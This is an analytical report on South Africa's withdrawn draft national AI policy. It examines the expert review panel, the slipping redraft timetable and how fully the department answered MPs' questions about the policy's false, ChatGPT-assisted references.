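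MPs asked what criteria Malatsi had used to select the panel. He said he had looked for a variety of skills and a balance between academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity. This describes the panel's makeup but doesn't explain why he chose these seven over other qualified people. A minister may reasonably choose his own advisers, but doing so weakens the department's description of the panel as "independent". The members do not work for the department, but they were chosen by the minister whose office failed to check the first draft. Mtsweni also works for a state research council, and Feela sits on a government commission.

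Malatsi said the panel had "a fair resemblance of the broad spectrum" of AI governance and of views on AI in society. His claim is stronger for governance than for views in society. In Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel*, Rosman says the drafting process must draw on research, industry, civil society, law, labour and the public sector. The panel covers research and law well, but its members' connections to industry are mostly indirect. It has no trade unionist, although MPs had raised AI's effect on jobs in February.

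The objection about cost was the easiest to answer, because the members are unpaid. It was also the least important, since fees for seven people would have been a very small part of the department's R2.55 billion budget. Unpaid service may even have a drawback, because the members have demanding jobs and the department can do little if they run late.

The proposed colloquium would have brought in more interests and more objections to the proposals, but it would probably not have improved the references, because participants would not have come to check citations. The department had received 32 submissions on its 2024 framework, and that broad input did not prevent the failure. A small group with written duties is better suited to examining evidence, while choices such as whether to create an insurance fund need wider debate.

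Malatsi and Morwane said the department would do both. Malatsi promised further engagement with outside stakeholders, and Morwane said wider engagement and public consultation would take place outside the panel process, before the revised draft returned for comment. In the press accounts, neither named the groups the department would consult or gave dates for meeting them.

### "The truth of the matter is we don't"

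The discussion then turned to whether the department was bringing in outsiders because the government did not have the capability to lead policy in a field that changes as fast as AI. "The truth of the matter is we don't," Malatsi replied, according to Moonstone. He said the department wanted to use the review to strengthen its own abilities through skills transfer and close work with the experts.

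The answer was candid and justifies having a panel, but it does not explain the false references. A department of AI specialists could have made the same mistake if none of them had opened the sources.

The department will still write the policy despite its admitted lack of capability, and the government can decline the panel's advice. Rosman told MyBroadband in June that under the terms of reference "they are not obligated to do everything we say". He accepted this, noting that the panel did not know all the political constraints. The arrangement has a good democratic reason behind it, since Malatsi, unlike the experts, answers to Parliament. But officials need a fair amount of expertise to know whether their reasons for rejecting advice are good.

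The panel's final opinion could make up for some of this weakness. It is supposed to state whether the new draft reflects the panel's recommendations, so it should show where the department did not follow them. MPs could then ask why, but only if the opinion is published, and the accounts of the hearing mention no commitment to publish any of the panel's advice.

There is even less provision for skills transfer. The panel's scope is limited to five tasks, none of which involves training officials. Officials may learn a good deal from working with Rosman and his colleagues, but the department has not assigned anyone to teach them.

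### Outside views on the new draft

The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) called for independent experts to scrutinise policy documents that draw on AI, and for clear accountability for decisions based on those documents. The panel partly meets the first request, given the reservations about its independence mentioned above. ASSAf also wanted inclusive consultation, and saw the withdrawal as a chance to produce a stronger policy.

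ASSAf's statement is relevant to Malatsi's claim that much of the substance "had not been widely contested". After the draft came out, the academy's AI Steering Committee said the country needed greater conceptual clarity, more coherent analysis and policymaking better informed by evidence. It also wanted the government to deal with fragmentation between institutions and to support African languages, local datasets and African scholarship. New citations would not address these criticisms, mildly worded as they are.

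In *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation* (2026), Bhaso Ndzendze, a professor of politics and international relations at the University of Johannesburg, welcomed both the panel and the department's investigation. But he argued that the withdrawn draft had overlooked how AI affects universities and their dealings with universities abroad. For example, two universities may want to offer a joint degree but have opposite rules on students' use of AI. The South African Qualifications Authority, which evaluates foreign degrees, may have to judge qualifications that students earned partly with AI's help.

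Ndzendze also objected that the draft omitted the Department of Higher Education and Training from its list of bodies that would help carry out the policy, although the draft proposed an AI skills strategy that would cover universities. He has a professional interest in the subject as his university's senior director for global engagement, but the omission is a fault if the government wants universities to deliver part of the policy. A reader could check every source and still miss it, whereas public comment is good at finding such faults. Several panel members work at universities, but Malatsi chose them for other expertise.

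By August, when the panel was due to be consolidating its advice, Malisa-van der Walt (2026) was arguing in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that the revised draft had to win back public trust.

### The formal withdrawal

While the department was planning the redraft, the original was still officially open for comment. Malatsi had announced the withdrawal on 26 April, but it took effect only on 12 June, when the Gazette carried his notice withdrawing the draft "in its entirety", as ITWeb (2026) reported. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the presidency, announced Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal on 5 June and gave a rather different reason from Malatsi's. In the remarks quoted by SAnews, she did not mention false references and said the withdrawal would allow a rework so that the policy achieved its goals and set national standards for the ethical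 use of AI.

The delay in formally withdrawing the draft probably misled few people, because Malatsi's announcement had been national news. It matters more to people who had already sent in comments. Their views on the seven proposed bodies, for example, would be useful to a panel assessing the same proposals, but the department's published plans for the review do not mention those comments.

### The timetable

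The department gave MPs a month-by-month plan, which The Citizen reported in most detail. The project has since fallen behind it.

| Stage | Plan given in May | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's review of the withdrawn draft | July, with advice consolidated in August | By late July the policy had a new direction |
| Redrafting | August to September | In late October the team was working towards a deadline of 30 November |
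| Submission to Cabinet | November 2026 | Now due by March 2027 |
| Publication for comment | January 2027 | After Cabinet's approval, so not before March 2027 |
| Final policy | By 31 March 2027 | No longer possible by that date |

Malatsi told the committee he was aiming for a finished policy within the financial year, to avoid a long "policy vacuum", but the schedule was very tight from the start. The public had about sixty days to comment on the first draft. If the department had published the second draft on 1 January 2027 and allowed the same time, comments would have closed on 2 March, leaving four weeks to consider them, revise the policy and take it back to Cabinet before the financial year ended. If it had published at the end of January, it would have had no time left.

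In September he committed to putting the new draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year, according to Schutters. In May that had been the target for the final policy, but it was now the target for asking permission to publish a draft. Van Rooyen (2026) confirmed in October, in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, that public comment would follow only after the Cabinet stage.

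If Cabinet approves the draft at the end of March 2027 and the Gazette publishes it as quickly as it did the first draft, the comment period will start in mid-April and close in mid-June, about a year after the original deadline.

Malatsi had warned MPs in May that the dates had "various dependencies", including dealing with Cabinet and following the rules on publishing drafts for comment. Neither accounts for much of the delay so far, because the department had allowed for both and the work was late before it reached either. Drafting was supposed to end in September, but at the end of October the team still had a month to go.

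A change in the policy's design may be a better explanation. According to *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026), the government now intended to provide guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies. Malatsi had told MPs that the new draft would build on the withdrawn one, and the May plan suited that kind of revision. A policy built on guidelines would need much more new text, and might also need a new impact assessment and new agreement between departments. The published plan set aside no separate time for the assessment or the agreement, unless the department counted them among the Cabinet stages.

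The new design would also spread the problem of verification across several documents. If health, finance and education each produce an AI strategy, each strategy may have its own drafters and reference list. The panel's five tasks do not cover these strategies.

The public will not see the redraft until Cabinet has approved it for comment, according to Whitehead's *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026). The officials rewriting it told MPs in November that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). Outsiders caught the false references in April by reading the published text, and they will again be able to check the references only after Cabinet has approved the draft. The department could let them start sooner by publishing the reference list on its own,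 which would reveal very little about decisions that ministers have yet to make.

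## What the committee asked and what answers it got

The public has to wait for Cabinet before reading the new draft, but Parliament can question the department about its work at any time. The Constitution gives parliamentary committees strong powers to get information from the government. On 26 May the portfolio committee relied on ordinary questions, and the department answered few of them in full.

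### What a portfolio committee can do

Section 55 of the Constitution obliges the National Assembly to oversee the national executive and hold it to account. Portfolio committees do much of this on the Assembly's behalf. Under section 56, a committee may summon any person to give evidence on oath or produce documents, require any person or institution to report to it, and compel them to comply. A 2004 law on Parliament's powers makes it an offence to ignore a summons without good reason.

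The committee could have demanded the dated drafts, the approval records and the Chilean document, but accounts of the hearing don't mention that it did. The meeting notice said the committee had "invited the department to account" (Parliament of South Africa, 2026). Committees normally invite witnesses, and this usually works because ministers have little to gain from staying away. But invited witnesses do not normally testify on oath and can more easily put off awkward questions.

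A committee has much less power over what happens next. It cannot discipline officials, which is the department's job, or dismiss a minister. It also cannot amend a draft policy, because the executive makes policy. If MPs disliked the proposed AI Insurance Superfund, for example, they could recommend against it in a report to the Assembly, but Malatsi could still keep it in the next draft. MPs would have more say if the government put the fund in a bill, which the Assembly can amend or reject.

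Accountability to Parliament means telling it what happened, explaining why, and facing consequences if the explanation is not good enough. By the time of the hearing, the DCDT had suspended two officials and promised a new draft, but it had not given MPs a full account of events. The Citizen quotes the department as calling the withdrawal "a necessary act of accountability". Withdrawing the draft corrected a mistake, but the department still had to explain to MPs how it had happened.

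### The MPs' verdict

ITWeb reports that MPs questioned the department's "brief" presentation and said it fell short of what was required. They felt it had dealt with "reactive remedial processes" rather than focusing on "what really happened". Apart from the word "brief", this is the reporter's summary of their views. ITWeb does not attribute these comments to particular MPs, and none of the accounts mentions a vote or resolution, so the criticism should not be read as a formal committee finding.

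The press accounts name only three MPs who asked questions: Diko and Subrathie of the ANC, and Nchabeleng of the opposition uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) Party. Searches in early December 2026 found no record of the meeting from the Parliamentary Monitoring Group, a non-profit that reports on committee meetings. It is therefore unclear whether any of Malatsi's DA colleagues shared the dissatisfaction.

The complaint was largely fair. The presentation Mzekandaba describes set out the expert panel's duties and the redraft dates in some detail, but the department's main comment on the failure itself was that an investigation was under way.

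The committee's notice described the meeting as a briefing on the "circumstances surrounding the withdrawal", so neither Malatsi nor his officials can have been surprised that MPs wanted to hear about them. In its defence, the department could argue that slides based on the notice's three agenda items would naturally be mostly about remedies.

The ANC Parliamentary Caucus had also asked in April for an account of the internal review. A month later the department had still not described it or said who was responsible for quality assurance.

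### Questions and answers

The table combines accounts from ITWeb, Moonstone and The Citizen. The last column is a judgement about whether each reply addressed the question, regardless of whether it was correct.

| Question | Who asked | Answer | How far the department answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the false references get through drafting, review and publication? | MPs, not named | Undeclared AI use, weak verification and gaps in skills | In part |
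| Did false references in a Chilean document end up in the policy? | Diko (ANC) | Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it | Deferred to the investigation |
| Did anyone use AI at any stage and, if so, did people oversee it? | Subrathie (ANC) | ChatGPT helped with editing; the ministry saw no red flags | In part |
| What guidelines does the department have for using AI? | Nchabeleng (MK Party) | People must disclose AI use, and the department needs internal guardrails | In part |
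| Could two officials alone be responsible? | MPs, not named | The department has both a systems problem and a people problem | In part |
| What more can the department disclose about the suspended officials? | Not named | Suspension does not imply guilt; MPs should wait | Deferred to the investigation |
| How did the minister choose the expert panel? | MPs, not named | He looked for a balance of skills | In part |
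| Why a small panel and not a colloquium? | MPs, not named | The department would also consult other people | In part |
| Who will pay for the panel? | MPs, not named | Members are unpaid; the department covers logistics | Fully |
| Does the government have the capability to lead on AI policy? | Not named | No | Fully |

The department did not fully answer any of the first six questions, which concern the failure and the people involved in it. Its only two full answers concern the redraft. This supports the MPs' complaint, because even under questioning the department was more forthcoming about its plans than about the failure.

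Subrathie, an MP, got an answer to only half of his question. The replies established that someone had used AI, but according to ITWeb's account, neither Malatsi nor Jordan-Dyani told him whether a supervisor had looked at what ChatGPT produced. That half was more useful because the answer would have shown either that a supervisor had also missed the false references or that the department had let officials use ChatGPT on a national policy unsupervised.

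The question was also slightly odd coming from Subrathie, because four weeks earlier he had issued the ANC statement, which claimed that internal investigations had confirmed the insertion of AI-generated citations. He may have wanted the minister to admit it in front of the committee. But if the study group did know this in April, he could have asked only the second half of his question.

Diko's question about the Chilean document was more productive. The director-general declined to confirm the link, which showed that the department either had not yet established where the references came from or was not ready to say. Without the follow-up, MPs could easily have concluded that the matter was settled.

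Nchabeleng asked which guidelines existed, but the answer he got was about guidelines that should exist. Malatsi also gave an incomplete answer to the MPs who doubted that only two people were to blame. He agreed that the fault went beyond individuals, but did not say which stage of review had failed or who was in charge of it. Such a concession can end a line of questioning too early, because an MP who has just heard the minister agree may not think to ask for details.

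None of the accounts mentions an MP asking whose job it was to check the references, which versions of the draft contained the list, or anything about Article One's letter to Malatsi. These are obvious questions, and MPs may have asked them without a journalist reporting it. If they did not, the committee is partly responsible for how little it learned.

### Fairness to the suspended officials

Jordan-Dyani gave a legal reason for withholding information. Moonstone reports that she told MPs the matter was subject to internal processes under public service rules and labour law, and that the department wanted to treat the officials fairly while those processes continued.

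The director-general had good reason to withhold some information. The officials' disciplinary hearings were supposed to begin within weeks. If she had set out the evidence against them in a public meeting, she might have influenced the people deciding their cases, and the officials could have used her remarks to challenge the outcome. The committee also had no pressing need for their names, since it cannot discipline anyone.

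The reason is much weaker for information about the approval process. The department could have told MPs the following without discussing either official's conduct:

- which reviews its procedures required before a policy went to Cabinet;
- whether the procedures made anyone responsible for checking references;
- when it sent each version to the minister's office, the impact assessors and the director-general clusters;
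- whether each version included the reference list.

Most of this would have been in the department's files. MyBroadband reports that Malatsi told MPs the department had begun investigating the sequence of events, so it was presumably already collecting the dates. Even a provisional one-page chronology would have answered much of the committee's main question.

The department's choice of what to disclose is also hard to justify as fairness to the two officials. It told a public meeting that they had acknowledged using ChatGPT and had not declared it, which could count against them at a hearing. But it did not describe the later reviews, which could help them by showing how many other people had let the list through.

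If some facts were too sensitive for a public meeting, MPs could have heard that part of the evidence in private. Section 59 of the Constitution lets a committee exclude the public when this is reasonable and justifiable in an open and democratic society. MPs could also have used section 56 to require a written report with the names removed. The written report would have been better, because a closed meeting would have withheld information that the public had a good claim to see, and MPs from rival parties might have leaked the sensitive facts.

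Fairness to the officials could justify only a delay in giving the committee a full account. The department meant to finish the process within 60 days, so it should have been able to give that account by late July.

### The November meeting

The committee does not appear to have received that account, or the updates that Jordan-Dyani had promised to give once the processes were over. Nobody has reported that the processes have ended, so the department may not technically have broken its promise. But the promise had no fixed date, which makes the updates easy to put off, and the committee is not known to have set a deadline.

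Malatsi said more in the meantime, but outside the committee. His September admission about the bibliography, which Whitehead reported, was plainer than anything in the accounts of what he told MPs in May. It concerned his own side's failure, so it could not have prejudiced the disciplinary cases, and he could have made it at the hearing.

When the committee tried to learn about the redraft in November, the officials rewriting the policy told MPs they had no mandate to brief them, TechCentral reported on 24 November. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) gave the same account. The team's deadline was then six days away, according to its own schedule, which van Rooyen had reported in October.

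The officials had a plausible reason not to discuss the new draft's contents, because Cabinet had not seen it. Describing proposals to MPs at that stage may commit ministers to something the ministers later reject. A mandate also has to come from above, so the officials in the room were probably not to blame.

The department had been less cautious with the previous draft, however. In February 2026, a month before Cabinet approved the policy, officials briefed the same committee on it, and Mzekandaba reported that they explained the remaining steps and when they expected to finish. The department could have given a similar progress report in November, telling MPs whether the panel had completed its advice, whether the new version's sources had been verified and who had checked them, without disclosing any of the proposals. After the failure of checking, it had more reason to brief them than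 it had in February.

Section 56 makes no exception for officials who lack a minister's permission, so the committee could have summoned them. Requiring a report from Malatsi would have made more sense, since he could give the mandate and, as a minister, must report to Parliament regularly.

At the same meeting, the committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. This would give MPs more power relative to the department, because the committee can only comment on a policy, while Parliament decides what goes into a law. The Constitution also allows a committee of the National Assembly to introduce a bill itself, unless the bill is about public money, so MPs would no longer have to wait for the department. They would need evidence for their own proposals, and someone would have to check those sources too.

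A new law might not create new institutions. Diko had addressed this in July, in a speech at a symposium run by the technology investors Naspers and Prosus. According to *Parly chairperson touts 'adaptive' regulatory regime* (Mzekandaba, 2026), she said the committee considered the existing oversight bodies "sufficient" if the government coordinated them better. She named the communications regulator, the Competition Commission and the National Consumer Commission, which were already dealing with AI products. The withdrawn draft had proposed seven new bodies, so the committee's chairperson and the department also disagreed about what the policy should do.

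She did see a gap in existing laws. In her view, they deal reasonably well with what goes into an AI system, such as data quality and privacy, and with what comes out, such as labels on AI-generated content, but not with how the system gets from the data to a decision. An AI Act could try to fill that gap by giving existing regulators new duties. This would be technically difficult, because even AI developers often cannot explain in detail how a model reached a particular answer.

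### Party rivalry

Malatsi might reasonably have expected a hostile committee, since he and Diko had been arguing in public since 2024.

Their first big dispute was over Malatsi's attempt to withdraw a bill about the public broadcaster, the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), from Parliament. In a statement by the Parliament of South Africa (2024), Diko called this unconstitutional, because bills from the executive belong to Cabinet as a whole and no minister can withdraw one alone. She dismissed his objection that the bill had no funding model as "unfounded, flimsy and inconsequential", but accepted that he had valid concerns about how much power it gave the minister over appointments to the board of a planned SABC subsidiary. In February 2025, according to the Parliament of South Africa, the committee postponed a briefing on the bill at Malatsi's request so that he could look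 for a solution with the deputy president and the Speaker.

They clashed again over Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Diko said that South African law requires historically disadvantaged groups to own at least 30 per cent of any company with the type of licence Starlink would need. In December 2025 Malatsi issued a policy direction on black economic empowerment to the communications regulator, and Diko saw it as an attempt to get around the rule. In a statement by the Parliament of South Africa (2025), she demanded that he withdraw it and accused him of an "antagonistic relationship" with the law and due process. She also quoted a committee resolution from May 2025 expressing "great concern" about possible overreach by the minister.

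Diko was already using harsh language about Malatsi in these disputes, before anyone had heard of the false references. She may have had reasons other than his belonging to a rival party. In both disputes she made a legal argument about the limits of a minister's power, and the committee had recorded a similar concern about Starlink seven months earlier.

Diko's position on the AI policy is harder to reconcile with that argument. In 2024 she relied on section 85(2) of the Constitution, which makes the president and Cabinet jointly responsible for preparing legislation and also for developing national policy. Cabinet had approved the AI draft for comment, so by her reasoning Malatsi should have gone back to Cabinet before withdrawing it. Instead, she publicly told him to scrap it, and he announced the withdrawal almost six weeks before SAnews reported Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal.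 None of the accounts mentions Diko or anyone else on the committee raising this.

She could answer that the SABC Bill was already before Parliament, so withdrawing it interfered with Parliament's work, while the AI draft was still in the government's hands. That difference is real, but it does not fully remove the inconsistency, because much of her 2024 argument was about Cabinet's powers. Party rivalry probably explains part of the inconsistency. Nobody may also have wanted to insist on procedure when the document was so obviously flawed.

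The ANC study group's April statement is the clearest evidence of rivalry. In it, the group said Malatsi had failed "comprehensively" and also asked him to come and explain himself. But the group also wrote that before the withdrawal it had been planning its own public participation process on the draft, which suggests that it cared about the policy as well as embarrassing the minister.

Party rivalry is a weaker explanation for the dissatisfaction at the hearing. Any competent oversight committee would have asked the reported questions, and Malatsi accepted the premise of several. Nchabeleng had no party reason to go easy on a DA minister, yet did not object to the use of AI itself. An MP from Malatsi's own party would have been just as dissatisfied with the department's failure to describe its review process.

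A better test would be how an ANC-led committee treated an ANC minister whose department had published false references. The immigration white paper is the most obvious comparison, but it doesn't provide that test because the minister responsible for it, Leon Schreiber, is also from the DA.
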